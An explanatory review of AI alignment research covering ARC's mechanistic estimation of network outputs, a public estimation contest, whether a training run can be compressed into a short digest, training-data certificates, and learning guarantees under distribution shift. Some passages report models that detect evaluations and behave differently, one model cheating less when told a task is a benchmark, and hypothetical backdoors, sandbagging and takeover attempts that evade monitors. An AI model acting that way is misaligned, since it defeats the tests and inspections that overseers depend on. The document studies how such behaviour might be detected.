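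Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the factorised algorithm's squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. They conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K for L hidden layers of width n, so deeper networks would need to be wider to keep the same bound.

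ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised it for real hardware. The saving in arithmetic is still a better test of the idea than running time, since most of the extra time comes from a small fraction of the operations.

### Events too rare to sample

The experiment more relevant to safety estimated the probability of a rare event. Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if a neuron's value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became that probability. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that much computation, sampling is worse than always guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. At probabilities 100 times lower than that, or about two in a million, the algorithm's typical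 error was still under 30%. Sampling would need about 6 million runs to do as well. The algorithm beat sampling and three other baselines until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

This works because the algorithm estimates the shape of the whole distribution and then calculates how much of it lies above 3. The shape is close to a Gaussian, so a few cumulants determine the tail quite well. A catastrophe in a trained model could arise without being part of such a tail. For example, a backdoor that responds to a single trigger barely changes the low-order cumulants, so an algorithm that tracks only those would miss it. The experiment shows that a mechanistic method can estimate the probability of events far too rare to find by sampling, when those events are the extreme end of ordinary behaviour.

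ARC hopes to use such estimates in training. A rare but terrible event might never occur during ordinary training, which would then do nothing to prevent it. If developers trained a model to reduce a mechanistic estimate of its expected loss, the estimate would include the event even if it never occurred. As a first test, Wu and colleagues trained a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide, using only mechanistic estimates. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because its guarantees no longer apply once training has changed the weights.

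### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC opened the problem to the public in May 2026 through a contest on AIcrowd. Entrants write a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. The program must stay within a fixed limit on arithmetic. Its score is the mean squared error of its estimates, reduced by up to half if it uses less arithmetic than the limit. Entrants may use any method, including sampling.

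The first full round, described in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the second round to help methods based on cumulants. Submissions close on 17 October 2026.

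| Networks | Width n | Layers L | L/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, main experiment | 256 | 4 | 1/64 |
| Challenge, warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Challenge, Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Challenge, Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

The Phase 1 result fits the conjectured error formula. With K = 3, raising L/n from 1/64 to 1/8 makes the bound 512 times larger. Phase 2 uses the same L/n as the experiment where cumulants performed better. If they perform better in Phase 2 too, that would confirm that they work in wide, shallow networks, but it wouldn't solve the problem of depth.

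The successful samplers chose their inputs carefully. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes a fixed set of inputs spread so evenly over a sphere that every polynomial of degree up to five has the same average over them as over the whole sphere. This entry scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling on the public test networks. It used the same inputs for every network, so it did not rely on understanding the weights.

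jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveys the entrants' own write-ups with the help of a language model. These results have not been through peer review, but several bear on ARC's question. One team improved on Wu and colleagues' method by keeping a compressed version of the fourth-order cumulants, which cut the error in the last layer by 77% compared with the third-order algorithm. The error was still about eight times that of well-chosen sample points. The same team also combined the two approaches, using an analytic calculation of the first nine layers to correct a sample average. This lowered the final error by 17.6%.

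Another entrant proved that, for an idealised, infinitely wide network of the same depth, no fixed set of up to 66,048 sample points with nonnegative weights can beat the best known set by more than about 0.023%. Further progress must therefore come from more efficient computation or from methods that adapt to the particular network, such as the combined approach.

ARC's principle would cover clever samplers as well as simple ones. A sampler is a program whose input is a string of random bits, so we can treat it as M and ask for a mechanistic estimate of its average output. Wu and colleagues conjecture that some mechanistic procedure can match any estimation procedure, if it has access to the process that produced the weights. The Phase 1 result doesn't refute this, because the conjecture is only that such a procedure exists, but it does show that the known mechanistic methods fall behind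 on fairly small random networks, which ARC considers the easy case.

### From random weights to trained models

ARC compares its work on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate after each step of training.

Training can create dependencies that low-order cumulants don't reveal. Suppose ten neurons hold independent values of +1 or −1, and an eleventh holds their product. Any ten of these eleven neurons are independent, so among cumulants of different neurons, only the one involving all eleven shows the dependency. A layer of 256 neurons has about 3 × 10²⁶ cumulants of that order, too many to track. The estimator would therefore need advice about which one matters, as in ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle.

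ARC's first serious attempt to handle trained weights is for a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. ARC uses a polynomial in the inputs to approximate the value just before the final activation function. The cumulants of that value together determine the network's average output, and each cumulant is an infinite sum of terms built from the polynomial's coefficients. ARC therefore has to find the coefficients and add up the terms.

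ARC solves the first problem by including the coefficients in π, which has enough room for them if the hidden layer has more than 1/ε² neurons. ARC also believes it can learn them alongside training. The second problem was only partly solved in 2025. Brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but for hidden layers that are large but not enormous, ARC was still looking for efficient ways to add up the terms and recognise which are negligible. Even a complete solution would cover a very narrow class of networks, since the first layer's weights and the inputs are random.

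ARC doesn't know how to match sampling on random MLPs that are narrow, or whose depth grows in proportion to their width. It expects recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, to be much harder, because they can carry out any computation and so may develop complicated structure even with random weights. ARC has not yet adapted the method to transformers.

Real inputs are a further problem, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of questions that people ask a chatbot. ARC is willing to learn this distribution from samples, reasoning that training has optimised a model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised the outside world in this way. Learning the distribution from a sample can also reveal more about the failure rate than testing the model on the same sample. Suppose x is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown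 mean, and a failure occurs when x exceeds 3. If the true mean is 0, the failure rate is 0.135%, and 100 samples will probably include no failures. But they will determine the mean to within about 0.1, which puts the failure rate roughly between 0.10% and 0.19%. This calculation depends on knowing that the distribution is Gaussian, and we know nothing comparable about chatbot conversations.

Finally, someone has to define what counts as a catastrophe. A more capable model could fool a detector built from language models, and then even an accurate estimate of how often the detector will raise the alarm would be falsely reassuring. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls choosing what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda. ARC also hopes to flag outputs that look normal but were produced for abnormal reasons, though the post acknowledges that nobody has turned this hope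 into a precise conjecture.

### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, says the plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation for what a network has learned is not much harder than training the network. He gives this bet less than even odds, but he is somewhat encouraged that in the history of mathematics, people have usually managed to explain by hand the phenomena they found by hand.

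He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. These goals include automatically finding explanations for models trained on real-world data, and using those explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. He thinks the attempt is worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about 2% in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

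ARC is a long way from these goals. Christiano says in the comments on his post that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. Explaining the models in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, would be a major milestone.

One commenter objected that alignment isn't a property of a model's computation. Whether an action serves someone's intentions depends on what they wanted, what they would have permitted and how the action affects others, and none of this is in the weights. An explanation could let us predict everything a model will do without showing us which of those actions are acceptable. This is correct, but it applies to any technical method, and accurate predictions would still help people who can recognise a bad outcome. Christiano describes a similar difficulty. ARC is working on quantities with exact definitions and plans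 to move on to things people can observe. Christiano has some ideas for handling facts that nobody can observe or define precisely, but he says they are far from a complete story.

Another commenter asked why a model that learns to game behavioural tests wouldn't learn to game the explanations too. Christiano replied that a deceptive model can behave identically to an honest one during training, so no measure of that behaviour can distinguish them. A mechanistic estimate can also account for what the model would do on other inputs, where the two models behave differently. He would still test any proposed method against a model that was trying to defeat it.

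Christiano illustrates the idea with a chess program that sometimes loses on purpose. The estimator would never report that the program wasn't trying, but its estimated chance of winning would fall in exactly those games. Similarly, an estimate of the chance that investigators would find something horribly wrong should rise when a model begins an attempt to take over. This fails if the model can take over without leaving anything for investigators to find. Christiano suggests asking what an investigation would find if people shut down all the AI systems at the most incriminating moment. He thinks answering such questions would achieve most of what ARC wants, but doesn't consider it foolproof.

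## Whether a short digest of training can replace the full training record

If a developer keeps a record of a network's training data, its random starting weights and the order of the examples, anyone with that record can rerun the training and study every step, not just the final weights. Eric Neyman of ARC asked how much the record would help someone understand the network, and whether a short summary of it, called a training digest, would help just as much. Aaronson presented the question in his October 2025 talk as a problem in pure complexity theory.

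In his version, f is a polynomial-time function that turns m bits into n bits, where m is larger than n, such as n². The input x stands for the training data and randomness, and f(x) stands for the trained model. Some properties depend only on f(x), so they are the same for any two training runs that produce the same model. Even so, they may be easy to compute only from x. The question is whether an efficient algorithm can turn x into a digest g(x) of O(n) bits from which all these properties are easy to compute. If n is a million and m is n², x fills 125 gigabytes, and the digest must fit in a small multiple of 125 kilobytes.

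The model f(x) determines every property in question, so it could serve as its own digest if we had unlimited time. If storage were unlimited, we could keep the full training record x. The digest could also be a list of answers if the questions were fixed in advance. The problem is hard because there can be far more possible questions than the digest has bits, and nobody knows beforehand which ones will come up.

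### A possible counterexample from modular arithmetic

Aaronson looked for a counterexample in the arithmetic behind RSA encryption. Let N be the product of two large secret primes p and q, and let f(x) = b^x mod N, the remainder when b^x is divided by N. Suppose p and q have 1,024 bits each, so that N has about 2,048 bits, and suppose x has about a million bits. Computing f(x) is still easy, because it takes about a million squarings, with a division by N after each to keep the numbers small.

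The properties are the values of c^x mod N, for every c that shares no factor with N. Aaronson takes b to be a generator, a number whose powers include every such c, but a product of two odd primes has no generator. The example works if the powers of b instead repeat with the longest possible period, λ(N), which is the least common multiple of p − 1 and q − 1. The period of every c divides λ(N), so c^x depends only on the remainder of x modulo λ(N). The powers of b take a different value for each remainder, so f(x) determines the remainder and hence c^x. Someone with x can compute c^x by repeated squaring, but computing it from f(x) alone seems hard. When c is a power of b, this is the Diffie–Hellman problem, which cryptographers widely assume to be hard.

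The natural digest is x mod λ(N), which has at most about 2,048 bits. For example, let N = 33 = 3 × 11. Then λ(N) is the least common multiple of 2 and 10, which is 10. The powers of 2 modulo 33 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 31, 29, 25, 17 and 1, and then they repeat, so b = 2 has the longest possible period. If x = 1,234,567, the digest is 7 and the model is 2⁷ mod 33 = 29. To find 5^x mod 33, we only need to compute 5⁷ = 78,125 and take its remainder modulo 33, which is 14.

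Anyone who could compute this digest from x and N could also factor N. Subtracting the digest from x gives a multiple of λ(N), here 1,234,560. Halving that until it is odd gives 9,645, and raising an arbitrary number, say 5, to that power gives 23 modulo 33. Squaring 23 gives 529, which is 1 modulo 33, so 33 divides 23² − 1 = 22 × 24. It divides neither 22 nor 24, so each shares a factor with 33, and the greatest common divisor of 22 and 33 is 11. For larger N, it may take several squarings to reach 1, but a randomly chosen starting number reveals a factor at least half the time. So if factoring is hard, computing x mod λ(N) from x and N is hard too.

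The example depends on the period being secret. If the modulus were a single prime p, every period would divide p − 1, and anyone could compute x mod (p − 1) as a digest. Aaronson told a reader of his blog that he had no counterexample based on ordinary Diffie–Hellman encryption, presumably for this reason. The modulus also has to vary, because for any fixed N there is an algorithm with λ(N) written into its code that computes the digest immediately, even if nobody knows how to find that algorithm. The question is whether a single algorithm, given N and x, can succeed for most choices of N.

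### Digests of another form

The factoring argument rules out any digest that is itself a short exponent. If y has O(n) bits and c^y equals c^x for every c, then x − y is a nonzero multiple of λ(N), and we can factor N as before. But a digest could take another form, such as the values of 2^x and 5^x modulo N, which are 29 and 14 in the small example. Their product is 406, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by N, the correct value of 10^x. This digest works for every c that is a product of 2s and 5s. It fails for most other c, and storing a power for each of many primes would take more than O(n) bits.

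A cleverer digest might cover every c. It would not obviously help anyone factor N, because whoever made it already had x and could compute every c^x. Aaronson says it is "totally unclear" how to compute any suitable digest without factoring N. That belief is reasonable, but the hardness of factoring is not known to imply it, so the example is only what he calls a potential counterexample.

The example also fails if quantum computers can make the digests. Shor's algorithm finds the period of b^x efficiently, and x mod λ(N) then takes a single division.

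### Pseudorandom data and hidden keys

In the discussion of his talk, Aaronson described a student's idea that avoids factoring by letting x be the output of a pseudorandom function. One way to fill in the details is to stretch a secret n-bit seed into n² random-looking bits, which form x. The model f(x) has 3n bits, each recording whether a published random subset of x's bits has an even or odd sum. Only 2ⁿ values of x are possible, so almost certainly no two of them give the same model. The model then determines every bit of x, which makes each bit a legitimate property that anyone with x can read off.

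No efficient digest can work here. If one did, we could compress x to O(n) bits and recover all n² bits of x. This is almost never possible for a random string, so we could use the compression to distinguish x from a random string, contradicting the security of the pseudorandom function. Unlike the argument about factoring, this one covers every form of digest. Cryptographers also have pseudorandom functions that they expect to resist quantum computers.

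Aaronson objects that x is no longer uniformly random. If it were, the 3n bits of the model would not determine the individual bits of x, so those bits would no longer be properties of the model. Real training data are not uniformly random either, so this difference may not matter much in itself. A more practical difficulty is that a developer who generated training data from a seed would normally keep the seed in the record, and it would make a perfect digest. The example requires a seed that never entered the record, perhaps because the data came from files that an outsider had encrypted.

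Geoffroy Couteau, a reader of the blog, proposed a version based on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute with encrypted data without decrypting it. Someone first publishes an encryption of a random key K. The training process then encrypts x and uses the two encryptions to compute an encrypted pair. The pair contains K and a hash, which is a short string that a fixed public function computes from K and x together. The encrypted pair is the model. The unencrypted pair would be a short digest, and the model fully determines it, but extracting it would require breaking the encryption. Cryptographers expect some homomorphic schemes to resist quantum computers.

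Aaronson liked the construction but objected that somebody must know K and withhold it. He found this hard to interpret for machine learning, where one would expect the record to include how the encryption of K was produced. The construction also seems not to fit Neyman's question, which concerns properties that are easy to compute from the full record, because a person who has x but not K cannot compute the hash. Including K in the record would fix this, but it would also make the digest easy to produce. A repaired version would need a property that x makes easy to compute without revealing K.

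Aaronson thought the modular example avoided his objection, because one could choose N at random without anyone knowing its factors. The usual way to make N is to multiply two known primes, but that would put p and q in the record and make the digest easy to produce. One would instead have to draw a very long random number, which usually has at least two prime factors too large for anyone to find.

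### Building an explanation alongside the network

ARC is betting that networks produced by training do have useful digests, at least for the questions it cares about. ARC's *Competing with sampling* expresses this in a "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, the claim that a mechanistic estimate can be as accurate as random sampling for the same computation. A training algorithm T takes a random seed s, which fixes the starting weights and the choice of examples, and produces the weights θ = T(s). ARC claims that every T has a companion algorithm E that takes the same seed and produces advice π = E(s), with

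Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

An estimator G that receives θ and the advice π, which takes the place of the digest, should then do as well as sampling at estimating the network's average output over random seeds s and random questions c.

This claim is weaker than a positive answer to Neyman's question, because G only has to estimate averages, may be as inaccurate as sampling, and may fail badly for a few seeds or questions. So a negative answer to that question wouldn't necessarily refute ARC's claim. In the modular example, c^x is not an average that anyone could estimate by running a model on random inputs, so the principle doesn't apply to it.

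ARC's claim is stronger because it limits running time more tightly. E may take at most a constant factor more time than training, whereas Neyman's question allows the digest to take any polynomial amount of time. If E takes as long as T, a $100 million training run ends up costing $200 million. ARC calls this an alignment tax of 100% and considers it a small price for avoiding catastrophe. But the formula would also permit a factor of 50, which few developers would pay for. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

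ARC has tried to make E concrete for its networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer is trained. The advice here consists of polynomial coefficients, and ARC wants an algorithm that computes them from the full training transcript in time linear in the transcript's length. Each coefficient is a weighted sum of the trained weights, so a change in the weights directly determines the change in the coefficients. If the first layer also changes during training, the coefficients are no longer simple sums of the trained weights.

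### Advice that the estimator has to trust

A record of training can contain information that the weights don't reveal in any usable form. *Competing with sampling* describes a training algorithm that draws many random candidates for the weights θ and keeps an unusually unlucky one. Suppose each candidate is a random function that outputs 0 or 1 on each of 1,000 inputs, and training keeps whichever of a million candidates outputs 1 most often. A typical candidate outputs 1 on half the inputs, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, and the highest of a million will reach about 57.7%. The excess comes from the selection and has no structural cause within the function.

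Suppose an estimator has time to check 100 inputs and assumes 50% for the rest. Its estimate would be about seven points too low, and its squared error would be roughly twice that of a sampler that checked the same 100 inputs. An explaining algorithm that had access to the training could include "best of a million" in π, and the estimator could then assume 57.7% for the unchecked inputs.

The estimator G cannot check this advice without a lot of computation, so it has to use the advice unchecked. ARC accepts this because the guarantee covers the whole procedure. If E produces good advice on average over the randomness of training, G's estimates will be accurate on average whether or not G can check the advice.

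Checking would take a lot of computation. An estimator that could not assume the advice was correct would have to allow for θ being the most misleading of all 2^|θ| possible settings, where |θ| is the number of bits in the weights. The chance that m random checks are off by more than ε falls roughly like e^(−2mε²). To make errors unlikely for all the settings at once, m has to be about |θ|/ε² instead of 1/ε². For a model with a billion bits of weights, that would take a billion times as long. ARC mentions a version of its principle with this extra factor but doesn't expect anyone to have enough computing power to use it.

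Unverifiable advice is reasonable when the developer runs E and wants to know the truth. But a developer could give an outside inspector θ and a false π, and nothing in the estimator would expose the deception.

### Short programs that take a long time to run

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* uses AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself, to suggest what a digest might look like. AlphaZero had no training set, so a random seed and a short program containing the game rules and the learning algorithm specify every weight in the network. In Neyman's terms, the record x is shorter than the model f(x), so x can serve as its own digest.

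This digest meets the formal requirements but has little practical value, because using it means repeating the training run. A polynomial time limit is too loose to rule that out. The post suggests that the advice might instead be a sequence of programs, starting with the short one, each longer than the last and faster at rebuilding the network. The longer programs would have to describe what the network has learned, because they would not have time to repeat the training.

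An appendix to *Competing with sampling* uses a stricter standard: a description is an efficient compression only if it is much shorter than θ and θ can be rebuilt from it in time O(|θ|). For example, a weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns meets this standard if each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. Those 2,000 numbers replace a million weights, and rebuilding the matrix takes one multiplication per weight. AlphaZero's short program would fail the test because it takes far too long to run.

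If π is an efficient compression, the estimator can check it by rebuilding the weights θ from it and comparing them with the originals. It would then apply to π a method designed for networks with no remaining structure. The hope is that any structure that could mislead an estimator would also make the weights compressible, so that a fully compressed network behaves like a random one. The post leaves open whether an explaining algorithm would have time to find the compression while training finds the weights.

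Much of this part of ARC's plan is still tentative. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. It says that good toy examples would be extremely valuable and that continued failure to find them would be a very serious warning sign.

### Watching training to get around obfuscation

Obfuscation can make a network's finished weights unreadable to any efficient observer. ARC plans to avoid this obstacle by noting new structure as training adds it to the weights. The post's author believes that any probe that has to work against an adversary needs such monitoring.

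The plan clearly works if somebody writes a readable program and then obfuscates it, because an observer can save the readable program and the obfuscator's random bits as a digest. Ordinary training may have no readable stage to save. It starts from random numbers and changes them slightly many times, and the result of each step could be as hard to interpret as the finished network. ARC hopes that small updates can keep an explanation current throughout training, but the modular example is a reason not to rely on this in general. An observer can watch and fully understand each of the roughly million squarings that produce b^x and still not know how to compress them into a useful digest. If trained networks are different, it must be because of something specific about how training works.

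Monitoring also has to begin early. A developer who further trains an existing model can record only the later steps. Any structure that formed earlier would have to be found from the weights alone, which is the problem monitoring was supposed to avoid.

### Certificates of which data were used

Cryptographers can already produce short records of training, but these serve a different purpose. The simplest is a hash of the training data. A modern hash can be 256 bits long no matter how large the data is, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A developer who publishes the hash before releasing a model is committed to the data, because anyone who later receives the data can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

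The hash does not make the model easier to understand. In the modular example, a hash of x would let someone confirm that 1,234,567 was the exponent, but it would not help them compute 5^x without x. Two sets of training data might also produce exactly the same model but have different hashes, whereas the properties in Neyman's question must by definition be the same for both.

A hash of the data also doesn't show that the developer used those data, or only those data, to train the model. A zero-knowledge proof can show this by letting a checker verify that every training step was correct without seeing the data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, consider such proofs too slow, since one system takes nearly a second per step for a network with only 10 million weights. Statistical tests take less computation. They rely on the fact that a language model briefly fits recent examples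 unusually well, which leaves a trace of the order in which it was trained on them. But these tests can confirm that a model was trained on the declared data and still miss that it was trained on other data too.

Liu and Sharma instead record a chain of hashes as training proceeds. For each step, the record commits the trainer to the batch of data and to the weights before and after the step. The system then repeats a random sample of steps to check that the declared training rule turns the earlier weights into the later ones. If it repeats 1% of steps, a trainer who falsifies one step has a 99% chance that it goes unchecked, but a trainer who falsifies 300 steps has only about a 5% chance that they all do.

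Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the system first multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix that reduces it to a much smaller sketch. Suppose a row of four weights has the sketch (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)/2. Changing one weight changes the sketch, so a cheater must change at least two to keep it the same. If the sketch instead contains k random combinations of the row's weights, the cheater must change more than k weights. A secret change must either alter the sketch or affect many weights, so the system can detect it more easily by repeating a step.

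Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, it made training at most 19% slower and increased memory use by at most 11%. While repeating only 1% of steps, it detected almost every attempt to add, remove or replace enough data to poison a model. The fast version relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's machine, and Liu and Sharma assume the trainer cannot forge its behaviour or extract its code. This engineering assumption provides weaker support than a standard hardness assumption would. They also describe a version that replaces the program with cryptographic proofs.

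Even a perfect certificate does not establish how the model will behave. It could show that a developer trained on exactly the declared text using the declared procedure, but the resulting model might still behave well only when it detects a test. A certificate can help with safety indirectly, by ruling out undeclared examples that someone added to plant a backdoor.

Liu and Sharma's method might also address the problem of trust in ARC's scheme. An inspector cannot check the advice π directly but could ask for evidence that the agreed explaining algorithm produced it during the actual training run. The method applies to any self-contained rule for updating a model's parameters, so if the explaining algorithm also works by small updates, the same kind of record could in principle cover π. Nobody seems to have tried this. The record would show only that the algorithm ran correctly, and whether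 its output is a good explanation would still depend on ARC's unproved claim about E.

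## Guarantees for a learned classifier when the inputs change

Aaronson claims that alignment can be seen as a problem of out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, meaning how a trained model behaves on inputs drawn from a different distribution than its training data. Any model that a reputable company releases will have told its testers that it wants to be helpful and would never assist with a biological weapon. The model may be sincere, in which case it will act the same way after release. Or it may have recognised the test and decided to wait for a better time to rebel. Its answers would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell which model we have without theorems about how it behaves on prompts unlike those it was trained on.

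Current models often recognise tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November 2026 study of six OpenAI models by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. The models wrote in their reasoning that they were in an evaluation in 57.0–83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6–23.5% of similar cases from real use. The test measured whether they respected warnings, and all six did 10 to 37 percentage points worse on it than in real use. Aaronson fears the opposite. What the models thought the test was for seems to have mattered more. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed its purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% when they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but a gap in either direction makes the test a poor guide to real use.

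### What PAC learning guarantees

The simplest theorem in PAC learning (short for "probably approximately correct") concerns a finite class H of hypotheses, the rules that the learner may choose from. One of them, the target, labels every input correctly. The learner sees m labelled examples drawn independently from a distribution D and picks any hypothesis that gets them all right. If

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε,

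then with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen hypothesis errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from D.

To prove this, we call a hypothesis bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs from D. A bad hypothesis labels all m examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them labels all m examples correctly is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

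Suppose H contains 2^100 hypotheses, as many as 100 bits can describe, and ε and δ are both 0.01. Then ln|H| is about 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, so about 7,400 examples are enough. Checking a single fixed model to the same standard takes about 460 tests without a failure, so choosing from 2^100 hypotheses requires only 16 times as many examples. For infinite classes, the VC dimension replaces ln|H|.

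The proof measures how bad a hypothesis is on the same distribution D that supplied the examples. A hypothesis that is good on D can still be bad on later inputs from a different distribution.

### Two models that no earlier data can separate

Suppose models A and B give the same yes-or-no answer to every input dated before 2032 and opposite answers to every input from 2032 on. All the training data come from before 2032. If A labels the training data perfectly, so does B, and no amount of additional data from the same years would rule out either model. The PAC theorem still holds, since both models have zero error on the training distribution.

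If 10% of later inputs are dated 2032 or later and one of the models is the target, the other errs on that 10%. Whatever a learner answers on those inputs, its error if A is right and its error if B is right add up to 10%, so at least one of them is 5% or more.

Other features of the input can act as the date does here. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempts Anthropic's Fable 5.2 model to cheat. Adding a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark lowered the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, since it comes from one task and a couple of days' work, but it shows a model whose behaviour depends on a cue that real users would never supply.

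### Assuming that the distributions are close

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) recover a guarantee by measuring how much the inputs have changed. Their example is a spam filter that a company trains on some users' email and then gives to a new user.

Take any two hypotheses in H and compare how often they disagree on training inputs with how often they disagree on new inputs. Let Δ be the largest gap between these two rates for any pair in H. (Ben-David and colleagues call 2Δ the HΔH-divergence.) Let λ be the smallest total that any single hypothesis achieves when we add its error on the training distribution to its error on the new one. Then every h in H satisfies

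error on new inputs ≤ error on training inputs + Δ + λ.

To prove the bound, let h* be the hypothesis that achieves λ. On a new input, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or h and h* disagree. They disagree on new inputs at most Δ more often than on training inputs. On a training input, they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

For models A and B, Δ is 10%, and λ is 0 because one of the two models is always right. The bound is therefore 10%, which is exactly the wrong model's error. The theorem limits how large either model's error can be, but it doesn't identify which model is wrong.

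We can estimate Δ from unlabelled inputs, in this case by counting dates. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution and a class of VC dimension d, the estimate adds a margin of

4√((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m).

For d = 100, m = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01, this is 22 percentage points, so the explicit bound is weak even for a modest class. The estimate is also hard to compute, because it requires finding the pair of hypotheses whose disagreements best separate old inputs from new ones. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that this is intractable for most reasonable classes, and they use an approximation in their experiments.

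A larger problem is that nobody can generally estimate λ without labels for the new inputs. Suppose the new user receives exactly the same mix of email as the old users but disagrees with them about 20% of it. Then Δ is zero and the unlabelled email shows no difference, but λ is at least 20%. Developers sometimes reduce the measured distance by giving more weight to the training examples that resemble the new inputs. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, points out that this can raise λ by any amount without the developers noticing.

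If the best hypothesis in H errs on 5% of training inputs, the standard approach finds a classifier with about that error and so guarantees 5% + Δ + λ. Stavropoulos also shows how to remove the 5% from this bound. His learner looks for a classifier h that, for every f in H, disagrees with f on new inputs no more often than f errs on the training data. This condition doesn't involve labels for the new inputs. If the distribution hasn't changed, λ is 10% (5% counted twice) and Δ is 0, so the guaranteed error falls from 15% to 10%.

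For language models, Δ itself is likely to be too large. Suppose H contains two models that behave differently exactly when a model would state that it is in an evaluation. They would disagree on at least 57.0% of test cases and at most 23.5% of real ones, based on the figures from the OpenAI study. Then Δ is at least 33.5 points, so even a perfect test score would guarantee only that the model errs on no more than about a third of real cases, and this guarantee weakens as models get better at spotting tests.

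### Permission to abstain

Instead of assuming that the new inputs are similar, we can let the classifier decline to answer. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, call this PQ learning, where P is the training distribution and Q is the new one. The learner receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it is willing to use h. With high probability, two rates must both be small:

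- the rate at which an input from Q is in S and h gets it wrong;
- the rate at which an input from P is outside S.

The second condition prevents the learner from rejecting everything. It concerns P because the inputs from Q might all be unfamiliar, in which case rejecting them all would be correct. The rejection rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs.

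The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier h on the labelled examples. It then searches the hypothesis class H for a c that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which c and h differ, then searches again using the inputs that remain. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

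When the search ends, h errs on at most a fraction ε of the new inputs it was given and did not reject. If it erred on more, the search would have found the target and continued, because the target is in H, agrees with h on the training examples, and disagrees with h on all those errors. With A as the classifier and ε below 10%, Rejectron finds B, rejects every input dated 2032 or later, and answers the other 90% correctly without determining which model is right.

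This guarantee holds even if an adversary studies h before choosing the new inputs, because the learner chooses S afterwards. A spammer who finds one image that the classifier gets wrong might send it a thousand times. Each copy may look normal, but Rejectron processes the whole batch and can find a c that differs from h on those copies. Goldwasser and colleagues tried this on handwritten letters. A variant of the algorithm reached high accuracy while rejecting mostly the repeated errors or, when the training data was all lower-case, mostly the capital letters.

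Learning with abstention needs far more data than PAC learning. Take a class of 2^100 hypotheses, which has a VC dimension of at most 100. The theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 2% on Q and a rejection rate of at most 1% on P after about 160 million labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones. PAC learning needs 7,400 examples. Much of the gap comes from loose constants, but some of it is unavoidable. Some classes provably need on the order of d/ε² examples, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the target error, whereas PAC learning needs roughly d/ε.

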